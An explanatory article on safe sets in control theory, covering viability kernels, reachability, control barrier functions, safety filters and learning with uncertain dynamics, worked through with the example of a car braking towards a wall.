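# Safe sets for AI agents whose dynamics are only partially known

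## What is a safe set, and what does it guarantee when the dynamics are known?

In control theory, a safe set is a set of states from which a controller can keep a system from ever failing. The system can be anything that changes over time and that a person or program can steer, such as a car, a drone, a power grid or a fishery. If engineers know exactly how the system responds to each command, they can compute a safe set and prove that a controller can always prevent failure if the system starts inside it.

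The proofs come from viability theory and reachability analysis. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s onwards, is the study of systems that must stay within constraints. Reachability analysis grew out of the pursuit games that Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, and researchers use it to find the states from which nothing can prevent a failure. Both lead to the same boundary. They matter for AI because the proof is about the set and doesn't depend on the controller used inside it. A neural network that nobody can prove anything about can drive the car, as long as a simple, proven controller takes over at the edge of the set.

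### Avoiding failure now and avoiding it for good

The state x of a system is a list of numbers sufficient to predict its behaviour. A controller picks a control u, such as a motor torque or a braking force, from the set U of commands the hardware can carry out. The dynamics are the rule f that turns a state and a control into the next state, f(x, u). The failure set contains the states that count as failures, and the constraint set contains all other states.

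A system in the constraint set has not failed yet, but it may no longer be able to avoid failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe a car nearing stopped traffic on a highway. If it accelerates, it does not collide immediately, but a few moments later braking can no longer prevent a collision. An alarm that responds only to present failures therefore comes too late.

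A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one control leads to a state that is also in it. The controller can apply such a control at every step, so checking single steps is enough to show that it can keep the system in the set forever. A control invariant set that contains no failure state is a safe set.

Finding some safe set is usually easy, but finding a large one is hard. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot in a static room is safe in any collision-free position at rest, because it can stay there forever, though a robot that never moves is of little use. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because the controller can follow the strategy for whichever set it started in. There is therefore a single largest safe set, called the viability kernel. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) defines it as the set of starting states from which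 some infinite sequence of allowed controls keeps every later state within the constraints.

The states outside the kernel, from which the system ends in failure whatever the controller does, make up the backward reachable tube. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains the states from which the system is in failure at exactly the end of a fixed period. Safety requires the tube because a crash before the end of the period also counts as failure.

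### A car and a wall

In one example, a car is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second each second. The state is the pair (d, v), and the control is the braking a, which can be anything from 0 to b. A negative d represents how far the car would have gone past the face of the wall, so the failure set is every state with d below zero.

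Under full braking the car stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. It stops in time exactly when that distance is no more than d, which gives

v² ≤ 2bd.

This inequality describes the viability kernel. Under full braking, each metre travelled lowers both sides by 2b, so a car that satisfies the inequality continues to satisfy it until it stops. A car that violates it cannot stop in time, even under full braking.

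With b = 8 m/s² and d = 25 m, the right-hand side is 400 and the limit is 20 m/s. A car at the same distance but moving at 21 m/s is still in the constraint set, since it hasn't hit the wall. It is also in the backward reachable tube, because even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall 1.8 seconds later at 6.4 m/s.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

The car has a formula because its best strategy is obvious. For most systems the best strategy is not obvious, and engineers turn to an algorithm:

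1. Start with the whole constraint set and call it K₀.
2. Delete every state from which no control leads back into K₀. Call the remainder K₁.
3. Treat K₁ in the same way to get K₂, and carry on.
4. Stop when a pass deletes nothing.

When the algorithm stops, every remaining state has a control that leads to another remaining state, so the result is a safe set. It is also the largest safe set. After n passes, Kₙ contains exactly the states from which the controller can avoid failure for n more steps, and every state in the kernel meets that condition for every n.

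The car example shows how this works in steps of one second, again with b = 8 m/s². Under full braking, a car moving at 20 m/s slows to 12 m/s over the first 16 m, slows to 4 m/s over the next 8 m, and stops after 1 m more. The first pass therefore deletes cars at this speed that are closer than 16 m, the second deletes those closer than 24 m, and the third deletes those closer than 25 m. Later passes delete nothing more at this speed, and the 25 m limit matches the formula.

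If there are infinitely many states, the deletions may never end. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the method to fisheries, explains that in general the shrinking sets contain the kernel and approach it from outside, while any safe set lies inside it. Stopping early is therefore dangerous, because the remaining set can still include unsafe states. After two passes, for example, the algorithm still keeps a car that is 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and that car will hit the wall at 4 m/s.

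How many state-action pairs must be deleted depends on the system. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied a simple model of running in which a body bounces on a springy leg and the controller chooses the angle at which the leg lands. On an 800 by 800 grid of state-action pairs, they started with the pairs that avoid a fall on the next step and deleted those that lead to a state with no surviving pair. They deleted almost none, because in that model an action that avoids an immediate fall nearly always leaves a way to keep running. By contrast, a car at speed can be tens of metres from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid hitting it.

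### The same set as a function

Deletion gives a yes or a no for each state. The safety value function V gives a distance as well. Let l(x) be the margin to failure in state x, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. V(x) is then the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it starts at x and the controller plays its best strategy. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

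V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The value V(x) is the smallest margin along the trajectory from state x when the controller chooses the best controls. It equals the smaller of the current margin, l(x), and the largest value the controller can reach at the next state. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero.

For the car, the margin is d, which shrinks until the car stops, so V = d − v²/(2b), the distance left after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s, V is 5 m at a distance of 30 m, zero at 25 m and −5 m at 20 m. We can check the equation with one second of full braking, which takes the car from 30 m and 20 m/s to 14 m and 12 m/s. V is then 14 − 9 = 5 m, the same as at the start.

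To compute V, one starts with V₀ = l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. The region where Vₙ is non-negative is the set Kₙ of the deletion algorithm. The starting point matters because the equation also has false solutions, such as a constant lower than every value of l, which would classify every state as unsafe. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) proves that if the iteration starts from a guess that counts too many states as safe, and if it converges, it yields the viability kernel.

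This method takes a lot of computation because engineers usually store V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, so many researchers train neural networks to approximate V and give up the automatic proof.

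### Control barrier functions

Often a smaller safe set will do, and a control barrier function describes one directly. It is a smooth function h, non-negative on the set and negative outside it, for which every state in the set offers some control that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under control u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0 and h cannot fall further. Mitio Nagumo found this boundary condition in the 1940s. Inside the set, h may fall, and it may fall faster when it is larger.

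An earlier definition required ḣ ≥ 0 for all states in the set, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call stronger than necessary. For the car, let h be the leftover road, d − v²/(2b). Under braking a, it changes at the rate −v(1 − a/b), which is negative for anything short of full braking, so a moving car would have to brake fully however far away the wall was. The weaker condition ḣ ≥ −α(h), with α(h) = 2h, requires only a ≥ b(1 − 2h/v). At 20 m/s, the car doesn't have to brake until the leftover road has shrunk to 10 m, which happens 35 m from the wall. The required braking then rises gradually and reaches b only when no road is left over.

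Many natural candidates for h fail, including the plain distance d. Its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly, so one metre from the wall at 20 m/s, no control satisfies the condition with α(h) = 2h. According to Hsu and colleagues, finding a valid barrier function is often difficult, and no general recipe scales to complex robots. They also note that wherever the safety value function from the previous method is smooth, it is itself a barrier function for the largest safe set. The leftover road is an example of such a function.

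Ames and colleagues prove that if h satisfies the condition and its gradient is nonzero on the edge of the set, any controller that obeys the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in the set. If the condition also holds outside the set, obeying the inequality returns the system to the set after noise pushes it out. The car cannot recover this way, because beyond the edge the formula requires more than b.

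### From a set to a safety filter

At runtime, a safety filter keeps the system in the safe set. A task controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the system would stay in the set, and if not, the filter replaces or corrects the action. The monitor and filter both rely on a fallback strategy that can keep the system in the set, such as full braking for the car.

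A filter based on V computes the next state under the proposed action and looks up its value. If the value is non-negative, the filter allows the action; otherwise it applies the control with the highest value. A filter based on a barrier function solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find, among the controls that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the proposed action. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, this problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

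*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares the two filters on a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s². The car starts 8 m from an obstacle, moving towards it at 6 m/s, and its task controller never brakes. The switching filter lets the car roll until it is 3.6 m away and then brakes with full force. The barrier filter, with α(h) = 2h, starts braking at 6.6 m, more gently. Neither car hits the obstacle. The switching filter intervenes as late as is safe, but if the task controller keeps pushing the system towards the edge of the safe set, the filter may turn on and off rapidly, which engineers call chattering.

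Hsu and colleagues prove that if the filter's check accepts the fallback strategy in the starting state, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever task controller it uses. The proof works because each action that passes the check leaves the fallback available at the next step, though the filter may never use it.

The theorem assumes that the filter's quadratic program always has a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases in which it has none because the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the filter must meet the control deadline with a fresh estimate of the state, and that it needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

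### Models and states that a network supplies

So far, an engineer has written down f and read x off instruments. In many AI systems, neural networks supply one or both. A learned model is a network that stands in for f, trained on recordings of a system to predict its next state from the current state and the control. When the observations are camera images or text, another network, called an encoder, turns them into a list of numbers called the latent state. A world model combines an encoder with a prediction of how the latent state changes with each action. Bajcsy and Fisac propose something similar for chatbots, whose state could be a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. The controller has access to the whole latent state, which makes it different from the hidden state, the part of the true state that the observations do not reveal, such as ice under the tyres or the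 intentions of the person typing.

### What the proof assumes

Hess and colleagues say that a filter can in principle cut the probability of an uncontrollable event to zero, but that this is an idealisation in practice. The guarantee depends on five assumptions.

1. The dynamics are correct. The rule f gives the state that the real system will reach, so that, for instance, the car's brakes really deliver 8 m/s².

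2. Disturbances stay within known bounds. Wind or another driver can push the system in ways that the controller does not choose. The computation then assumes the worst disturbance at every step, and replaces V(f(x, u)) by its minimum over all disturbances within the bounds. Bansal and colleagues treat a second aircraft in this way, as an opponent that tries to cause a collision within the limits of its own controls. A disturbance beyond the bounds voids the proof. Even within them the edge of the set needs care. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that a standard theorem linking the sign of V to safety lacked a convexity condition on what the disturbance can do. They also require the failure set to include its own boundary, so that touching the wall counts as a crash and safe states have V strictly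 above zero. In their view none of this should worry practitioners.

3. The controller sees the full state. Both the monitor and the fallback take x as given. If a sensor reads 25 m when the wall is 20 m away, the filter accepts a speed of 20 m/s, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

4. The failure set is correct. A filter that knows about the wall does nothing for a cyclist whom nobody entered as an obstacle.

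5. The computation is exact. The deletion algorithm operates on arbitrary sets, which no computer can do in general, as *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) points out, so programs work on grids. The classic grid version, by Patrick Saint-Pierre, approaches the kernel from outside and generally includes some doomed states, according to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017); their share falls as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) contains a more general warning: on a finite grid the computed kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation. Time steps raise a similar problem, since a check at each step can miss a collision between two of them. To keep the proof, an engineer has to bound these errors and shrink the set accordingly.

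## How is a safe set computed when the dynamics are known only within bounds?

The proofs so far require the exact rule f. Engineers rarely have it, but they can often say how wrong a model might be. They may know that a car's brakes slow it by between 2 and 8 m/s², depending on the road and the tyres. Such bounds are enough for a proof, which treats everything within them as possible and keeps only the states from which the controller can avoid failure in every case.

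### An adversary within the bounds

Instead of a single next state f(x, u), the model now gives a set F(x, u) of all the next states that the bounds allow. In continuous time the set contains rates of change, and the statement that the real rate always lies in it is a differential inclusion. As with disturbances, the computation assumes the worst at every step, as if an adversary were picking from this set to cause a failure. The safety value function becomes the value of a game:

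V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over x′ in F(x, u) of V(x′) }.

V(x) is now the margin that the controller can guarantee whatever the adversary does. The largest robust safe set consists of the states where V(x) is at least zero.

The deletion algorithm changes in the same way, but its result depends on who moves first. In the formula, the controller commits first and the adversary responds, and the states that survive every pass form the leadership kernel. If the controller sees the adversary's current move before choosing, each pass deletes only the states where the adversary has a move for which no control keeps the system in the remaining set. The surviving states then form the discriminating kernel, which can be larger than the leadership kernel.

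The safe set can depend on whether the controller chooses its command before or after learning the model's error. For example, a robot on a ledge has to turn left to stay on, but its motor may be wired backwards. If it knows the wiring, it can always turn left. If it doesn't, neither command is safe under both wirings. A controller usually cannot see a model's error in advance, so the computation should assume that the controller commits to a command first. For the car, the order makes no difference because full braking is best however strong the brakes are.

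### What caution costs

The adversary's best choice is always the weakest braking, 2 m/s². The condition v² ≤ 2bd therefore becomes v² ≤ 4d, and the highest safe speed at 25 m from the wall falls from 20 to 10 m/s. A car moving at 20 m/s now needs 100 m to stop.

If the brakes deliver 8 m/s², this caution is unnecessary. The robust set's conservatism is the share of the true viability kernel that it leaves out. On a plot of speed against distance, the area under the limit is proportional to the square root of b, so the robust set has exactly half the area of the true kernel.

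The adversary can also change the dynamics at every step, pushing left now and right a moment later, whereas a real modelling error might push the same way every time. The method can therefore reject states from which every real system within the bounds would stay safe. With wide enough bounds it rejects every state, leaving the filter no safe set to enforce.

### Why the error must be on the inside

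The robust set is an inner approximation of the true kernel, so it leaves out some safe states but contains no doomed ones. A safety filter that uses it will sometimes interfere unnecessarily. An outer approximation, such as the set the deletion algorithm leaves when it stops early, contains the whole kernel but may also include doomed states, so a filter that uses it gives no guarantee. It can still be used to show that a state is doomed, because every state outside it is.

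The robust set is control invariant because, from each of its states, the controller has a control that keeps the system in the set under any dynamics within the bounds. Not every set inside the kernel is control invariant, since the strategy that keeps the system safe may take it out of the set.

If a program overestimates the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, the complement of that estimate is an inner approximation of the safe set. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* uses this to get a cautious answer at any grid resolution. *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (2025) applies it to systems known only from data, for the related problem of reaching a target without breaking a constraint. Its outer set covers the starting states from which at least one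 system that fits the data succeeds, while its inner set contains only states from which all of them do.

### Grid error as an adversary

The same game can account for the error introduced by a grid. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Alexander Liniger and John Lygeros computed safe sets for model cars on a track 37 cm wide, with grid points 4 cm apart. A real car is almost never exactly on a grid point. Suppose it is within r of one, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, so two states a distance r apart lead, under the same control, to next states at most Lr apart. The car's next state is then within Lr of the one computed for the grid point. Liniger and Lygeros let the adversary shift the next state by up to Lr at every step and computed the discriminating kernel. They proved that from any state in a cell around a grid point in the kernel, some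 control keeps the car in the kernel. The controller may move second because it can measure where in the cell the car is.

The adversary's moves must also be restricted to a grid. This can invalidate the guarantee, because a move that causes a failure may not be on the grid. The published algorithm includes a correction for this.

Computing the safer, robust kernel took nearly 44 hours on a grid of 65 million points, compared with five for the ordinary kernel. In simulation, the robust kernel slowed the cars only slightly, from a mean lap of 8.57 seconds to 8.60. But when Liniger and Lygeros placed obstacles at difficult points on the track, the robust kernel was empty for one layout, even though the controller using the ordinary kernel drove through it without trouble.

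In simulation, the ordinary kernel led to no violations of the track limits and the robust kernel led to one. Over 200 seconds on the real track with real cars, there were 42 violations with the ordinary kernel and 46 with the robust one. Liniger and Lygeros attribute most of the increase to the mismatch between the real cars and the model. Their adversary covered only the grid error, so their proof did not cover this larger error.

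### Bounds from measurements

To cover model error, an engineer needs bounds on the dynamics themselves. A Lipschitz constant can supply these too, because it limits how much the dynamics can change between a state where they were measured and one where they weren't.

Suppose a test at 10 m/s measures braking of 6 m/s², and the braking changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 20 m/s, the braking must be between 4 and 8 m/s². A second test, at 25 m/s, measures 5 m/s², which puts the braking at 20 m/s between 4 and 6 m/s². Both bounds hold, so the engineer can keep their overlap, 4 to 6 m/s². *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) uses this rule to bound every unknown term in a system's dynamics, with data from the system's current trajectory. *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*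 (Ornik, 2019) uses only the dynamics at one state and a bound on their rate of change to compute states that an aircraft in distress could certainly reach.

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, skip the model and work with the quantity that the reachability computation needs. This is the Hamiltonian, H(x, p) = max over u of p·f(x, u), the fastest rate at which any control can raise the value function when its gradient is p. Each data point i records a state xᵢ and the velocity vᵢ with which the state was changing. Their replacement is

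Ĥ(x, p) = max over i of ( p·vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖‖p‖ ).

For each recorded velocity, the formula subtracts the most the velocity could have worsened between xᵢ and x, then takes the best result. Ĥ therefore never exceeds H. Choi and colleagues prove that the value function computed from Ĥ also never exceeds the true one, so the resulting set is an inner approximation of the true safe set.

All this depends on L. Choi and colleagues say that L can come from prior knowledge or from the data, but the steepest change in a finite set of exact measurements may understate the true L and can't overstate it. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valid L is hard to certify from finite data, and that a single constant has to fit the place where the dynamics change fastest, so it is too cautious elsewhere. The paper instead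 uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every state. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The guarantee becomes probabilistic, in that the computed set lies inside the true one with a confidence that the engineer chooses.

One test used 100 exact observations of a system with two state variables and measured how much of the true safe set the method recovered. It used two ways of setting the width of the bounds. One gives a guarantee for all states and controls, and the other only for the points on the solver's grid.

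| Confidence demanded | Recovered, guarantee everywhere | Recovered, guarantee on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 99% | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 99.9% | 48.7% | 68.3% |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% shrinks the safe set by about 14 percentage points in the first column and about 6 in the second. The first rule is also more cautious than necessary. When Oh and colleagues set the confidence level to 50%, the bounds held with 99.7% probability. The test was favourable, because they drew the true dynamics from the same Gaussian process that the method assumes.

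Knowing the form of the equations helps more. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) studies systems whose equations are known apart from some constants, such as a lunar lander with unknown ratios of thrust to mass. Each measurement narrows the possible range of these constants, which are the same in every state, so the bounds on the dynamics don't widen with distance from the data. In a two-variable example, 20 noisy samples from a single trajectory were enough to compute a set that lay inside the true safe set. When Liu and colleagues used the best estimate of the constants and ignored the uncertainty, the computed set included unsafe states.

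### Bounds from an ensemble of networks

When the model is a neural network, there may be no known equations and no useful Lipschitz constant. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) based the bounds on how much several networks disagreed. They trained five networks on the same data and used the average prediction as the model. They let the adversary shift that average by up to three standard deviations of the five predictions, so the bounds are narrow where the networks agree.

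The error bounds also depend on the control u. The networks have the form f₁(x) + f₂(x)u, and each part has its own error, d₁ and d₂, so the total error is d₁ + d₂u. If the motor's effect is uncertain, a weak command gives the adversary a smaller range of errors to choose from than a strong one, and the controller can take this into account when choosing a command. If the bounds depended only on the state, the adversary would have the same range even when the motor was off.

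Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. They trained the networks on 300 samples and compared four sets of bounds:

- With no allowance for error, the computed set included states outside the true safe set.
- With a uniform bound, the safe set was empty. They obtained the bound by conformal prediction, which picks a threshold from held-out data so that a new case drawn in the same way exceeds it with at most a chosen probability, here 5%. The largest errors anywhere determined the allowance everywhere.
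- With bounds that depended on the state but not on the control, the set was no longer empty, but it was smaller than the one from the full method.
- With bounds that depended on both, the set was the largest of the three cautious ones and lay entirely inside the true safe set.

The full method also recovered more than the two other cautious methods at every other training-set size they tried.

They then trained an ensemble for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load at constant speed and had to stay inside a rectangle. The robot left the rectangle from both starting states they tried when the safe set and controller were computed from the average prediction alone. It stayed inside from two nearby states when the ensemble bounds were used instead. It also left the rectangle under a filter based on a standard textbook vehicle model, but stayed inside under one based on the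 ensemble. These are only a few runs, but the failures are what one would expect from an overly large safe set.

The method's proof requires the real error to be within the bounds at every state, and neither kind of bound ensures this. The conformal bound has a statistical guarantee, but it allows 5% of cases to exceed the bound, and the safe set it produced was empty. The ensemble bound produced a useful set, but nobody has proved that the real error stays within it, since five networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Wang and colleagues call the spread among the networks a heuristic measure and acknowledge that it may not reflect the real errors.

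### What data can guarantee without a bound

Some methods do without bounds and rely on samples alone. Korda (2020), in *Computing controlled invariant sets from data using convex optimization*, needs only a list of pairs, each a state and the state that followed it. The method looks for a function v that satisfies

v(x) ≤ dist(f(x, u)) + α·v(proj(f(x, u)))

for every state and control. Here dist is the distance by which the next state leaves the constraint set, proj moves that state back to the nearest point in the set, and α is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Any such v is a lower bound on the total discounted distance by which the system must leave the set. That total is zero exactly on the viability kernel, so the region where v is at most zero contains the kernel. Raising v as far as the inequality allows shrinks the region towards the kernel. The problem is a linear program, which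 computers solve efficiently, and the data enter by imposing the inequality only at the sampled pairs.

This set is too large, and the excess consists entirely of doomed states, which is the wrong kind of error for a safety filter. In a two-variable test with no control and 30,000 samples, the set was 20.9% too large with polynomials of degree 10 and 11.7% with degree 20. Korda also offers a version he calls conservative, but it enlarges the set further to make sure that no safe state is missing. He notes that a similar program for the complement would give inner approximations.

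Because the program checks the inequality only at the samples, even the outer approximation may not contain the whole kernel. In the degree-20 test, it left out 0.018% of the kernel. Korda proves that the volume of the error is small with high probability if there are enough samples, but the number his bound requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. To guarantee that the outer approximation contains the kernel, he again needs a Lipschitz constant.

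Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, weaken the guarantee instead. They study systems without a control input and look for almost invariant sets, where the states from which the system leaves the set at the next step make up at most a fraction ε of the constraint set. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, their method needs only 688 random starting states, however many variables the system has. But the guarantee applies to a state picked at random, and a task controller that keeps pushing towards the edge may spend much of its time in the 1%.

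### When the bound is too small

Suppose the engineer assumes braking between 2 and 8 m/s², but ice has reduced it to 1.5. A car 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s is on the edge of the robust safe set, so the filter accepts its state. Under full braking it hits the wall at 5 m/s. The calculation can't detect the error, because V depends only on the assumed bounds. The error first becomes visible when the car brakes and slows less than expected, and a car at the edge of the set is by then too close to the wall to stop.

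The guarantee therefore holds only if the true dynamics stay within the bounds. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats the bounds as part of the system's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. That makes the condition explicit, but someone still has to check that the system is operating within that domain. The check is harder for a world model, where the bounds have to cover errors in predicted latent states.

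### Updating the set during operation

Bounds can also change while the system is running. If measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the car's maximum safe speed at 25 m rises from 10 to 15.8 m/s. Using the new bound requires a new safe set, and for most systems the computation is too slow to repeat during operation.

One solution is to compute sets before the dynamics change. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) computed the set as a function of the system's parameters, so a parameter change required only a new lookup, but it left uncertainty about the parameters to future work. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) corrected the undamaged system's reachable sets after a fault. It produced guaranteed inner and outer approximations of the damaged system's reachable set, given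 a bound on how fast the system's path could deviate from the original.

Obstacles can change too. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train one network to give the value function for any arrangement of obstacles. They warn that such a network can overstate or understate safety, so it may label unsafe states as safe for rare arrangements. Their training method is designed to make any remaining error understate safety.

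Narrowing the bounds on the dynamics enlarges the safe set and keeps the system inside it, but widening them shrinks the set and may leave the system outside. A car moving at 15 m/s, 25 m from a wall, is safe if its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. If rain then cuts their deceleration to 2 m/s², the car will hit the wall at about 11 m/s, however quickly the filter updates its set. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Rai, Meier and Shih (2020) began with a conservative safe set and updated it as the robot gathered information about its own dynamics. An agent can collect that information by exploring, as long as it stays inside the set it has already proved safe.

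## Can an agent learn its dynamics without leaving the safe set?

An agent can, with high probability, learn its dynamics without leaving the safe set if its engineer supplies in advance a set in which the agent is already safe and a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change between neighbouring states. Neither comes from the data the agent collects, and in practice engineers often guess that limit.

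### Why data alone are not enough

Any finite set of measurements is consistent with infinitely many dynamics. A car whose brakes have worked at every speed up to 10 m/s might brake just as well at 11 m/s, or not at all. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that safe learning is generally impossible without further assumptions. If the dynamics can jump, a slight change in the controller can lead to drastically different behaviour. A smoothness assumption rules out such jumps. The agent also needs a starting point that is known to be safe, since otherwise its first action might cause a failure. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) needs only one control that is known to be safe.

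With both assumptions, the car can learn about its brakes safely. Suppose every test starts 25 m from the wall, and the engineer knows only that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², so the highest speed known to be safe is 10 m/s. The car makes an emergency stop from 10 m/s and measures braking of 5.5 m/s² at every speed on the way down. If the braking changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, it must be at least 4.5 m/s² at all speeds up to 15 m/s. This raises the known safe limit to √(2 × 4.5 × 25) = 15 m/s. If the brakes in fact deliver 5.5 m/s² at every speed, a stop from 15 m/s raises the limit to 16.2 m/s, and the next stop raises it to 16.5 m/s. The car approaches the true limit of 16.6 m/s without ever driving at a speed from which it might be unable to stop in time.

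### The exploration loop

Most methods for safe exploration repeat the same steps:

1. Fit a model to the data so far, with confidence bounds. For a Gaussian process with best guess μ(x, u) and uncertainty σ(x, u), the bounds have the form |f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u), where β sets how cautious they are.
2. Compute the set of states that are safe under every model within the bounds, as in the robust computation of the previous section.
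3. List the state-action pairs in that set whose next state is also in the set under every such model.
4. Choose the pair with the largest uncertainty, drive the system there and measure what happens. A backup controller takes over if the system comes to the edge of the set on the way.
5. Add the measurement to the data and start again, until the uncertainty inside the set is small enough.

Step 4 favours uncertain states because a measurement where the model is already accurate would hardly enlarge the set. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) applies the same preference in a controller that plans several steps ahead. The controller seeks high uncertainty along the whole planned path while satisfying the safety constraints.

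Step 2 takes the most computation. Instead of considering every model within the bounds, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite number of models drawn at random from the Gaussian process. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, so a plan that is safe under all of them is probably safe in reality. The paper proves how many draws are enough in the worst case, and reports that far fewer gave safe behaviour in practice, though the proof doesn't cover that smaller number.

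### The 2017 theorem and its test

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the loop works for a system with noisy sensors but no random disturbances. Their safe set is a region of attraction, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays there and converges to a target state. They describe it with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley. If the controller lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most a constant c, those states form a region of attraction.

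If L is the Lipschitz constant of v, the confidence bounds imply that the value of v after action u is at most

v(μ(x, u)) + Lβσ(x, u).

This must be lower than v(x), by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. To choose β, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the formula

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here s bounds the measurement noise, γ is the most information that the measurements so far could carry about the dynamics, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail. The smoothness assumption is that the norm of the unknown part of the dynamics is at most B. The norm is a number that grows as a function becomes larger or more jagged.

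The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the computed region lies inside the true one and that no measurement takes the system out of it. It also guarantees that, after finitely many measurements, the agent has explored everything an ideal learner could explore if it started from the same set and knew, to within a chosen error, the effect on v of every action inside that set. The δ covers all states and all rounds together, so exploring for longer doesn't add to the risk.

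Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, had already explored safely with a fixed controller. The 2017 method also improves the controller as it learns. In its test, a motor had to keep a simulated pendulum upright, but was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the method had trained a small neural network as the controller and enlarged the estimated safe region, which stayed inside the true safe region.

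The theorem doesn't fully cover this test, however. The formula's value for β was so conservative that Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 instead. With that value, the bounds are likely to hold at any one state, but not at every state at once. They also used an approximate search for the controller and gave up the guarantee of progress.

### Learning a system that is itself noisy

Brogat-Motte and colleagues extended the loop to systems subject to random disturbances of unknown strength, such as a drone in turbulence. Their agent explores whole plans, such as a sequence of directions to fly in. It runs a plan many times and estimates where the system is likely to be at each moment. From this it calculates the probability that the system is outside the failure set and the probability that it ends up where someone can reset it for the next run. A regression extends both estimates to untried plans.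 The agent then picks the most uncertain plan for which the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough.

They prove that, with high confidence, every plan the agent tries meets the required probabilities. The loop stops when the uncertainty reaches η, and the agent's prediction errors are then at most proportional to η. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the number of plans N grows no faster than 1/η³, and about N³ runs of each plan are enough. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound on N by 8 and the corresponding number of runs per plan by 512.

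The safety condition applies to each moment separately. If the required probability is 90%, the system has at least a 90% probability of being outside the failure set at any given time. But different runs can fail at different times, so the probability that a run fails at some point can be higher than 10%.

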